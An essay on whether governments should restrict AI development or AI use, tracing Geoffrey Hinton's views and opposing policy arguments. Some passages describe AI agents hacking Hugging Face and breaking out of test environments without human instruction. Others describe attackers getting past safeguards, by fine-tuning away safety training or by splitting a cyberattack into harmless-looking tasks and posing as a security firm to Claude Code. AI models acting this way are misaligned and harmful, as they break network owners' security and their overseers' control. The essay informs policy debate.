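# Restricting AI development or restricting its use: responses to the misuse of dual-use technology

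## The backhoe comparison and the choice it poses

A dual-use technology can be used for both good and harm. Software that finds weak points in a computer network, for example, helps both the people who guard the network and the people who want to break in. Governments can try to reduce the harm by restricting what people build and who may build it, restricting who gets access to the result, punishing those who misuse it, or preparing society to withstand misuse. Legislators now face that choice with artificial intelligence (AI). An early, compact statement of it comes from a magazine interview about a board game.

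In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind team, beat the South Korean grandmaster Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. The Canadian magazine Maclean's interviewed Geoffrey Hinton about it in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*. Hinton, a computer scientist who then divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, had worked for decades on neural networks, the pattern-learning programs behind AlphaGo. The interviewer asked whether it was preposterous to fear that AI would come to dominate humanity. Hinton first described the good that the technique was already doing in search and speech recognition, and might soon do in climate science and genomics. He then compared it to a backhoe, which digs holes in the road but can also knock your head off. People would think it "silly" not to develop a backhoe for that reason, he said. Bad things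 can happen when "evil people" use a new technology, but Hinton considered that "more a question of the politics of the technology".

Asked next about lost jobs, Hinton declined to predict more than five years ahead and returned to the subject of harm. He said people should mainly be asking how to "improve our political system" so that nobody can use the technology for bad purposes, rather than how to "cripple this technology" until it is harmless.

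The interviewer asked Hinton about machines dominating people and about machines replacing them, and both times he answered by talking about people who misuse machines. The interview is therefore more useful as a source on misuse than on the separate danger of AI systems escaping human control.

One answer is about whether to build AI. It holds that the benefits are large, so the possibility of harm is no reason to abstain. Anyone who thinks that some AI systems should not exist, or that only some companies should train them, rejects this answer. Hinton later allowed, as MIT Sloan reported, that stopping might be rational, though naive to expect. The other answer is about where to apply the remedy, and a person can accept the backhoe comparison and still dispute this answer. "Cripple" is a harsh word for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which AI companies now do routinely. "Improve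 our political system" could mean stricter laws against misusers or institutions sturdy enough that the misuse fails, and these would need different programmes and budgets.

Ten years later, American politicians are arguing about much the same question. On March 20, 2026, the White House released a National Policy Framework for AI, a set of recommendations to Congress that creates no legal obligations itself (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the framework would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for the unlawful conduct of third parties, while leaving general laws against fraud in place. It addresses state law and does not settle what the federal government may do. By December, three proposals in Congress would each have given a new federal regulator the power to block dangerous models, according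 to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues add that this would in effect formalise what the same administration already does, so the White House does not consistently favour one side.

### The terms of the dispute

Misuse here means "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define it in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. This excludes accidents and incompetence. A fraudster who has a chatbot write deceptive emails is misusing it, but a doctor who trusts its wrong answer is not. Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as harmful depends on one's values, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. The European Union's AI Act uses the word more loosely. Its definitions,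 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, whether or not the user means harm.

The three recurring roles are the developer, who trains a model; the deployer, who builds it into a product or service; and the user, who operates it. One company can hold all three. The AI Act instead calls the party that develops a system and puts it on the market a "provider", and anyone who uses a system professionally a "deployer". Yesiltuna (2026) shows that an earlier version of the Act called the latter a "user". A hospital that runs a chatbot it bought is therefore a deployer under European law but a user in the ordinary sense.

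An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A company can publish them, or it can keep them private and let customers send requests through an interface. People often call open-weight models open source, but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or code.

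Publishing a model has benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, lists several: researchers can study the model directly, small organisations can adapt it to minority languages, and users can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Websites that host models can take down their copies, which deters casual misusers, but the copies on private disks remain. The developer also loses sight of what people do with the model and cannot stop them from removing its safeguards. However, the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of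 the danger from these models.

### One system, from training to harm

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that happens to be very good at finding flaws in software. A security firm wants to use it to repair a hospital's network, while an extortionist wants to use it to break into the same network and lock the patient records. Who could stop the extortionist, and when?

The first stage is training, which requires chips, data, know-how and skilled people, and a government can regulate whoever supplies them. In October 2022 the United States restricted the export of AI chips to China, partly to prevent uses such as domestic surveillance. Governments can also regulate the developer by banning certain training runs or attaching duties to them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning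 that a model will exceed 10^25 operations of training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training. The developer can also change what the model learns, as OpenAI did when it removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. This would work badly in the hospital case, because the extortionist wants the same skill that the security firm is paying for. A development rule is a legal duty or ban that applies to building or training a system, or to those who do it.

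Before the company releases the model, a legislator can require tests or official approval. These rules still bind the developer, but they restrict releasing the model rather than building it. The company can also choose to give access to progressively larger groups while it watches for trouble. If it publishes the weights, the law can also address the websites that host them.

If the company keeps the weights and sells access, it gains another chance to intervene. It can check who its customers are, forbid certain purposes, screen requests and answers, keep logs and cut people off. A company may adopt these access controls by choice or because the law requires them. But the security firm and the extortionist may type the same words. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. That person may be a criminal or may be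 looking for vulnerabilities to fix. A pattern across many requests is more telling than any single request. If the company publishes the weights, it loses most of these controls. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

A use rule applies to what someone does with an AI system, so it can bind the extortionist who carries out the attack. Ordinary criminal law often covers the same conduct without mentioning AI. In the United States, unauthorised access to a computer network can already be punished by up to ten years in prison, whatever tool the intruder used. Many misuses also require something besides AI, and the law can regulate the suppliers. The design for a new toxin is of little use without the chemicals to make it, so governments restrict those chemicals, and they could also require companies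 that synthesise compounds to screen their orders.

How much damage the break-in does depends on how well the hospital has prepared. If it has divided its network into isolated parts and keeps backups offline, it may be able to keep treating patients and restore the records without paying a ransom. This capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from an attack is called resilience. Rules at this stage apply to possible victims and to those who run the systems they depend on. The security firm's own use of the model counts as part of the defence.

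Afterwards the police look for the extortionist, while legislators examine what went wrong and can shift some of the cost to companies that made the harm possible. American law, for example, lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Legislators can also fix a weak procedure. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student confessed. Partly in response, the federal government's comment portal now has tests to block automated submissions.

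Anderljung and Hazell call this sequence the Misuse Chain and compress it into three links: the capability to do harm, the harm itself and the response. Late in the chain, the authorities know what the person made and did with it, so they can target the misuse. Early on, they know almost nothing about intentions, and a restriction affects the security firm along with the extortionist, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. However, a rule for the developers of the most powerful models applies to only a handful of them, most of them rich and easy to find, while users are numerous and widely dispersed.

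### When a user retrains the model

When a model's weights are open, building can continue after use begins, contrary to what the sequence above assumes. Suppose the extortionist downloads a model that refuses to help with break-ins and trains it a little further on examples in which it complies. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually takes much less data than the original training. It is then unclear whether the extortionist is a user or a developer.

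In practice, people who modify an AI model are both using and developing it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies a model that somebody else built, including individuals, universities, start-ups and multinationals. They report that the hosting site Hugging Face alone carried more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. Most of these people are doing something useful, such as fitting a general model to medical work. But the research they cite shows that fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's safety training while leaving its abilities largely intact. This can also happen by accident, when someone retrains a model on harmless data. Closed models don't avoid the problem entirely, since some companies let customers fine-tune them through an interface. One group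 of researchers used such an interface to make OpenAI's GPT-4 act on harmful instructions without triggering the company's checks.

Under the Commission's non-binding interpretation of European law, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Williams and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. If compute is roughly proportional to cost, fine-tuning this model would take under 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. The threshold serves its purpose of sparing thousands of people who make harmless modifications from paperwork, but it also means that someone who removes safeguards will almost never have a developer's duties.

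A legislator could instead require the original developer to anticipate such changes, for example by testing what a model can do after hostile retraining. Williams and colleagues think some duty of this kind will be necessary, although no developer can foresee every alteration. A legislator could also ban specific alterations. The British Crime and Policing Bill, as they described it in 2025, would create an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. This would restrict development, since it bans making something, but it would apply to the misuser rather than a technology company.

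### Four positions and four questions

People who accept that AI is dual-use fall into roughly four camps. Some would punish misuse and leave development unrestricted. Others would restrict what companies build and who may build it, because they doubt that anyone can contain certain capabilities once they exist. A third group would let developers build the most capable systems but control who gets access to them and for what. The fourth would focus on strengthening society's defences, because they think some misusers will always get through. Most governments combine these approaches, but they still have to decide which to rely on when the approaches conflict.

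Much of the disagreement rests on matters of fact. The first is whether the authorities can still control misuse once a capability has spread. If police can find and deter people who run altered models on their own machines, punishment may suffice. Otherwise, the case for acting earlier is stronger. The second is whether anyone can hold development back, or whether a ban in one country would only hand the work to a rival in another. The third is how severe the harm is and whether defenders keep pace with attackers. Severity matters because a court cannot reverse an epidemic the way it can order a fraudster to repay money. The last is how much each kind of rule costs and who pays. A reporting duty that a large developer passes to its legal department may put a start-up with three employees out of business.

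## What the comparison assumes, and how Hinton's view moved

Hinton's backhoe comparison took up a few sentences of a magazine interview and left most of its assumptions unstated. Written out in full, as an argument against restraining development, it would go roughly like this:

1. A tool is neutral. It is neither good nor bad apart from what people do with it.
2. The benefits of AI exceed its harms.
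3. When someone misuses a tool, the blame lies with that person.
4. Politics, meaning laws, police and public institutions, can restrain the people who would misuse it.
5. Therefore governments should not restrain its development.

The conclusion is broader than anything Hinton said. He objected to abandoning the technology and to "crippling" it, and requiring a model to be tested before release does neither. But legislators need to know whether the broader conclusion is correct.

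The claims about neutrality and blame are philosophical, and no experiment could settle them. Whether politics can restrain users is a question of fact. The claim about benefits is partly factual and partly philosophical, because it requires estimating the harms and then deciding how to weigh a cured disease against an emptied bank account.

If something in AI's design favours harm, then AI is not neutral. People can object to the design itself, and the designer shares responsibility for the harm. The conclusion could still hold if the benefits are large and the police can deal with people who misuse AI.

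If AI's harms exceed its benefits, there is a case for not building it at all. Greater benefits are a reason not to abolish it, but some restrictions could still be worthwhile. Suppose a model does 100 units of good and 30 of harm, and removing one of its abilities would reduce the good by 5 units and the harm by 20. The model is worth having either way, but the restriction raises its net benefit from 70 to 85.

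Even if the person who misuses a technology deserves all the punishment, someone else may be better placed to prevent the harm. A burglar is entirely to blame for a burglary, but people still lock their doors. Similarly, American law makes banks pay for card fraud that other people commit.

The argument depends mostly on the remaining claim, that politics can restrain users. If it can, there is little reason to burden the people who build AI. Otherwise, the harm will happen even if the tool is neutral, the benefits are large and the user is guilty. In 2016 Hinton named restraining users as a goal but offered no evidence that it was achievable.

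### Whether tools are neutral

Philosophers of technology have argued for decades about whether technology is neutral. Joseph Pitt defended its neutrality in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". He argues that people, not objects, have values. Someone who inspects a bridge or its blueprints, he says, will find materials and measurements but nothing that could count as a value. He also rejects the idea that an object carries its maker's values, because many people with different aims help make most things.

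Langdon Winner took the opposite side in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built so that buses could not pass. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would then have had trouble reaching the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because the law already kept buses off the parkways. Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power. For example, a country with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command to control them, whatever its citizens think of hierarchy.

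Pitt can reply that any prejudice was Moses's and not the bridge's, and he may be right. But a low bridge stops buses whether or not it contains a value, and legislators care mainly about that effect.

David Morrow restated the dispute more usefully in *When Technologies Make Good People Do Bad Things* (2014). He takes the neutrality thesis to mean, roughly, that a technology can have bad effects on balance only if its users have vicious preferences. He treats people as weighing the drawbacks of an action against its benefits. A new technology changes the drawbacks, so it can change what people do even if their preferences stay the same.

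In a hypothetical fleet of ten fishing boats, an extra day at sea would bring each boat 3 units of income and cost it 4, so none goes out. Sonar cuts the cost to 2, so every boat goes out and gains 1. But each boat's extra day also depletes the stock, which costs the other nine boats 5 units in total. When all ten go out, each boat gains 1 from its own trip and loses 5 from the others', so the whole fleet is worse off even though nobody intended harm.

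The fishers are not misusing sonar, since they intend no harm. But Morrow suggests extending the model to people who have some wish to do wrong and some reluctance to act on it. A tool that makes the wrong cheaper or easier will lead some of them to do it. For instance, a would-be fraudster who can't write good English might give up the idea, but go ahead if a chatbot can draft the emails. So even if Pitt is right about where values reside, a new tool could increase crime. Neutrality in Pitt's sense is very little reason for governments to leave development alone.

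### The rules for real backhoes

Governments regulate backhoes fairly heavily. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires construction employers to use tractors and loaders with roll-over protection, a reinforced frame or cab that keeps the driver from being crushed if the machine tips over. OSHA also sets standards for the frame's strength. The legal duty falls on the employer, but manufacturers have to meet the standards if they want to sell to builders. European law binds manufacturers directly. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to replace an older directive in January 2027, they must assess a machine's risks, reduce them through design and document this work before selling the machine. The assessment must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes predictable carelessness. The AI Act uses the same phrase.

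Other rules apply to the operator. OSHA requires employers to use only operators with suitable training or experience, and Massachusetts also requires a licence. Before digging, an American operator must contact a call centre, usually by dialling 811, so that utility companies can mark their buried pipes and cables. The federal version of this rule, which protects pipelines, exempts homeowners who use only hand tools, because a spade can do less damage than a backhoe.

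So anyone who wants AI treated like a backhoe should accept some rules on how companies build it, though nearly all such rules for backhoes are meant to prevent accidents. A roll-over frame, for example, protects a driver who misjudges a slope. Nobody requires manufacturers to design a backhoe that an operator cannot use to knock a pedestrian's head off on purpose. In July 2008 a construction worker drove a front-end loader into traffic in Jerusalem and killed three people before security forces shot him. Manufacturers still sell loaders that could be used the same way. Since Hinton was talking about "evil people", machinery law mostly supports his point.

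Cars are a partial exception. In the 2021 infrastructure act, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. Police and courts had punished drunk driving for decades, and it still killed about 10,000 Americans a year, so Congress turned to the manufacturers. The requirement gives manufacturers a duty to guard against conduct that is already a crime, though drunk driving is not misuse in the strict sense, because drunk drivers rarely mean to hurt anyone.

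The agency missed its November 2024 deadline and still had not issued the rule in January 2026, when the House of Representatives voted down an amendment to cut off the funding. One difficulty is that the device must stop drunk drivers without stranding sober ones. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so if every car had the device, an error on one trip in 10,000 would strand tens of thousands of people daily.

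The EU Machinery Regulation contains another exception, requiring manufacturers to design control systems that can withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. If an excavator has a network connection, someone who has never been near it can attack it. The usual division of responsibility, in which makers prevent accidents and the police deal with assaults, may depend on the attacker having to be physically at the machine.

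### Where AI differs from a backhoe

A second backhoe costs nearly as much to make as the first, while copying a trained model takes only storage space and the time to transfer it. Police can impound a backhoe and be sure it will do no more harm, but if they seize one computer with a downloaded model on it, every other copy still works.

One operator can also reach many more victims with AI. The Jerusalem attacker could hit only what was on the street in front of him. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into around 30 targets, including banks, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale AI cyberattack without substantial human intervention (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with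 the AI endgame*). This case is weaker evidence about lone criminals, since a government backed the group.

A backhoe attack is also easy to notice, because the machine is large and loud, and witnesses can call the police while the attack is happening. Someone who misuses AI can work indoors in another country, and the victim of a forged email may not notice for weeks. But Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempted break-ins, which it could do only because the attackers were using a model that Anthropic ran itself.

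Finally, a backhoe does not dig by itself. Over the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked the start-up Hugging Face without any human telling them to. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models, several of which also happened during tests. The backhoe argument blames a malicious user, but these cases were not misuse, because no person intended the harm.

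Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Even if he is right, the developer would be responsible, much as a manufacturer is responsible for a digger with faulty brakes.

AI is easy to copy, can be used to cause harm from far away, and is hard to see in use, all of which make it harder for politics to restrain its users. Restraining them may still be possible, and AI may also help the police. But because of these differences, society's success in living with backhoes is poor evidence that it can handle the misuse of AI in the same way.

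### Hinton on misuse

Hinton's statements moved in this direction. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, he said it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using AI for bad things, as Daniel reported in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023). This cast doubt on the political remedy he had relied on in 2016. He still wanted development to continue because the possible benefits were so great, but with comparable resources going into safety. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that if the United States stopped, China would not.

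By February 2024, Hinton was urging regulators to stop companies from releasing large models openly, according to *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024). At a conference in Toronto, he said that bad actors can fine-tune these models for harmful purposes, and he compared open release to selling "nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. This limit on release would still leave companies free to train whatever models they liked.

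A backhoe is too harmless a comparison for AI, but the comparison to nuclear weapons leaves out AI's benefits. Hinton himself pointed out this omission in July 2025, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, while AI is mostly very good and has so many uses that nobody can stop its development. AI is also harder to monitor, since an inspector would need access to all of a country's servers.

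In August 2024 Hinton joined the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in writing to California's leaders to support SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test the most expensive models and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) begins its account of the dangers with the misuse of AI to attack critical infrastructure and develop weapons, and adds that autonomous agents compound these dangers.

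The four professors instead compared AI to aeroplanes and medicines, which they argued became safe because industry and governments worked at it. They said AI needs a similar effort because companies have "massive incentives" to neglect precautions. They stressed that nobody would need a licence or permission to train a model, so Hinton could support the bill without giving up his view that AI was worth developing. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in a separate statement, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

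Opponents of the bill made an objection that sounds much like Hinton's view in 2016. According to NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, citing his own reasons.

Hinton explained his worry more fully that December, when he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said it would soon be relatively easy to design something like Covid with AI, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He said that releasing the weights of large models made this much easier, and he called releasing them "crazy". Deterrence works badly against such a person, and punishment after an epidemic comes too late. He used "misusing" loosely, though, to include job losses and growing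 inequality.

Hinton still looked to politics for a remedy. In the July 2025 interview he said that technology companies were pushing politicians in one direction and the public needed to push them in the other, as it had on climate change. In 2016 he had wanted a political system that could restrain people who misuse AI. By 2025 he also wanted it to stand up to the companies. He also suggested that the people with the most resources build powerful, benevolent AI systems to keep malicious ones under control, which would require more development at the frontier.

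The sharpest contrast with the backhoe came in an interview that TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* covered on November 4, 2026. In 2016 Hinton had said that people would think it silly not to develop a useful machine because it could kill someone, but in the interview he said that humanity might have been "better off never developing" AI. The remark is tentative, but it puts in doubt the claim that the benefits exceed the harms, which he had stood by through all the earlier changes. He was also worried about a widening gap between rich and poor and about the use of AI to shut down financial systems or cause power cuts, so it is unclear how much of his regret is about misuse.

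### Hinton on AI taking control

Hinton told Rogelberg that there is a "big distinction" between bad actors misusing AI and AI itself becoming a bad actor. Most of his best-known warnings concern the second danger. He told Zhao (2025) that he had gone to the press in May 2023 to warn that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, could take control. He added that the risks from misuse were more urgent.

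Hinton's view of this danger changed because he came to expect superintelligence sooner. In the 2016 interview with Maclean's, he expected human-level AI to take more than five years and refused to guess any further ahead. In 2024 he said that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off, and that he wished he had worried sooner. His earlier belief that it was far off helps explain why he answered a question about machines dominating humanity with a remark about digging equipment.

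He also proposed different remedies for the two dangers. In his *Banquet speech* (2024) at the Nobel ceremony, he asked governments and international organisations for "urgent and forceful attention" to the short-term risks, such as surveillance, phishing and engineered viruses. To prevent a takeover, he asked for research into how to keep AI systems from wanting control.

Hinton's statements about slowing AI development have varied. In February 2024 he said he had not signed the previous year's call for a pause because he didn't think slowing down could solve the problem. In July 2025 he saw no chance of stopping development. Three months later he signed an open letter in favour of prohibiting the development of superintelligence, as reported in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. These positions are compatible if he thought a ban desirable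 but unlikely, which is close to what he had said in 2023. By November 2026 he was "definitely" among those who want to slow AI down, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He was also unconvinced that American companies must continue in case China gets there first, although in 2023 he had cited China as a reason a pause would not work.

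The open letter of October 13, 2026, which Hinton signed with about 400 other scientists from 34 countries, belongs mainly to this second line of concern. It followed incidents that summer in which models broke out of their test environments. The signatories want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious failures, which would eventually become public. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement, but the scientists consider voluntary commitments inadequate.

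Disconnecting a model during testing, as proposed, would not stop a customer from misusing it after release. People may cite the proposal in favour of development rules generally, because it would regulate how companies develop and test AI, but Hinton's support for SB 1047 and his objection to open weights are much better evidence of what he thinks governments should do about misuse.

On the day the letter appeared, the Guardian published an interview with Hinton, who estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The bus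 analogy leads to the opposite advice from the backhoe analogy, partly because a crash would hurt everyone on board, while a backhoe threatens only the people near it. Most misuse of AI is closer to the backhoe in this respect, although an engineered epidemic would be an exception.

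## The case for punishing misuse and leaving development free

The simplest way to deal with misuse is to punish the people responsible and leave everyone else alone. Supporters would prosecute someone who uses AI for fraud or extortion as if they had used any other tool, and would put no special duties on the companies that build AI models. An article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum sums up the position in its title, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

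Punishment comes after a technology has been used, when courts can tell an extortionist from a security firm that uses the same tools. It also leaves honest people free to try a new technology without asking for permission.

### Hammers, computers and email

Matt Perault, who works on policy for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that governments have long regulated technology by punishing misuse and leaving development free. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, he writes, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers don't create separate rules for making hammers. Likewise, no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable.

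Perault's main precedent is the internet. He credits a 1992 act of Congress with helping the internet to boom, and points out that the act put no burdens on the protocols, the shared technical rules computers use to exchange data. Developers could build whatever they liked on the protocols for websites and email, and anyone who broke the law while using them was responsible.

Perault adds that a rule about how engineers train a model does not change a criminal's liability. The law already forbids fraud, civil rights violations and deceptive business practices, including when people use AI to commit them. If enforcement is weak, governments can train prosecutors to build AI cases and help agencies share what they know. He would accept new laws that respond to a demonstrated risk and do more good than harm. But he expects development rules to favour large companies, which can assign dozens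 of lawyers and engineers to compliance.

His employer, a16z, has a financial interest in this conclusion because it has invested in AI developers that would have to comply with development rules. That is a reason to check the examples, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

A hammer is a poor comparison for AI because nobody can copy a hammer or use it from another country, and governments do regulate the manufacture of many machines that are more dangerous than a hammer. The internet is a better comparison, but its record is mixed. Leaving designers free gave the world email quickly, and few people would want to undo that. But the email protocol of the early 1980s did not check whether senders were who they claimed to be, so anyone could send a message that seemed to come from a bank. Fraudsters used this weakness to steal from people. Punishing them did not fix the protocol, and email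 providers took about two decades to start adding systematic checks.

### What a maker can promise

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard raised a different objection to development rules in April 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) compares an AI model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. The makers of such general-purpose software cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. If the law makes them liable for that harm, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make these tools. He thinks this could even reduce safety, because fewer outsiders would be able to examine the models for problems.

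Howard is right that no developer can guarantee that a model will never be misused, but legislators can require less than a guarantee. The law expects pharmacists to check prescriptions even though they can't be certain that customers won't misuse the drugs. The version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had failed to take appropriate safety measures, and it covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, as VentureBeat reported. Howard was commenting on an earlier draft. His argument is much stronger against making developers liable for every misuse than against requiring them to take reasonable care.

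Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also opposed the bill. He distinguishes between a technology and its applications, and in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* (2024) he gives two examples of regulating applications. One is the Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews. Ng doubts that anyone could train a model to refuse to write them, because a spammer and a real customer who wants help would make the same request. The other is the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would impose civil penalties for creating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. It would apply equally to someone who used an AI image generator and someone who drew the picture in Microsoft Paint. When Ng wrote, the Senate had passed the bill unanimously, but the House had not yet voted.

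Both rules target the harm and leave model developers alone, but they don't settle what to do about companies between the developer and the user. In September 2024 the Commission brought a case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant had a feature for generating customer reviews. It accused Rytr of giving subscribers the means to deceive people, although the subscribers would be the ones posting the reviews. In December 2025 the Commission set aside its order against the company. Ng praised the Commission for targeting only the application, but in this case it took two different views of what counted as an application.

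Yann LeCun has held a similar view for years. In 2021, when he led AI research at Facebook, he said he generally favoured regulating "a particular application rather than a technology" (*Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*, The Star, 2021). In 2024 he opposed SB 1047 and said many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. In June 2026, after the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, he compared the decision to banning the printing press. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." LeCun also has an interest in the outcome, since his new company, AMI Labs, is building open-source AI.

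The printing press is a better comparison than the hammer because people learn things from AI models. Limiting the models therefore also limits what people can learn, and governments have a bad record of deciding what the public may read. Unlike a book on network security, though, an AI agent can break into a network itself.

LeCun accepts some kinds of safety standard. In Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the test environments behind the summer's break-ins "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft if it had proper safety standards, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported (Park, 2026). The comparison is surprising from an opponent of development rules, because regulators must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers.

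### Why a model cannot judge its user's purpose

Howard and Ng both assume that a developer cannot build a model that helps honest people and refuses criminals. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this is difficult because whether an output is harmful usually depends on circumstances that the model has no information about.

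Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick the reader into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline at work and ask the reader to click a link. A real colleague could send exactly the same words. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show to the model. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

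The same problem comes up in biology. Making a biological weapon involves obtaining materials, growing cells and keeping them alive, and most questions about this work are ordinary questions in synthetic biology. To guarantee that it never helped, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Even a model that only told the truth could be useful to a propagandist, who could ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did.

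They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. They first included intimate images of non-consenting adults in this exception, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine who has consented. A developer can still decide to block all nude images, because blocking them would harm society much less than blocking all emails. The correction improves the argument because a developer can nearly always prevent a misuse by refusing a broad enough category of requests, and the question is how much legitimate use that would prevent.

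That is also the main weakness in using the argument against every safety measure in a model. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some measures work best in the model and others work best elsewhere, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. A model that refuses a narrow set of the most dangerous biological questions could not stop every attacker, just as the police cannot, but it might obstruct an amateur while inconveniencing a few researchers.

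The phishing example also dates from when most people asked a chatbot for one piece of text at a time. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context that was missing in 2024. But criminals can divide the work so that each part looks harmless. The group behind the break-ins that Anthropic reported in November 2025 did this, and told Claude Code that it was working for a legitimate security firm.

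Testing before release has a related limit. A May commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting a model might encounter, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommends checking models continuously while they are in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor still give developers some responsibility. They want anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. This is easier than training the model to refuse, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has already happened. They also think that developers, who profit from good uses, have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of bad ones, although they know of no legal tool that would achieve this. Their argument is good support for the claim that developers cannot prevent misuse through design,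 but it does not show that punishing users is enough.

### Video recorders and file sharing

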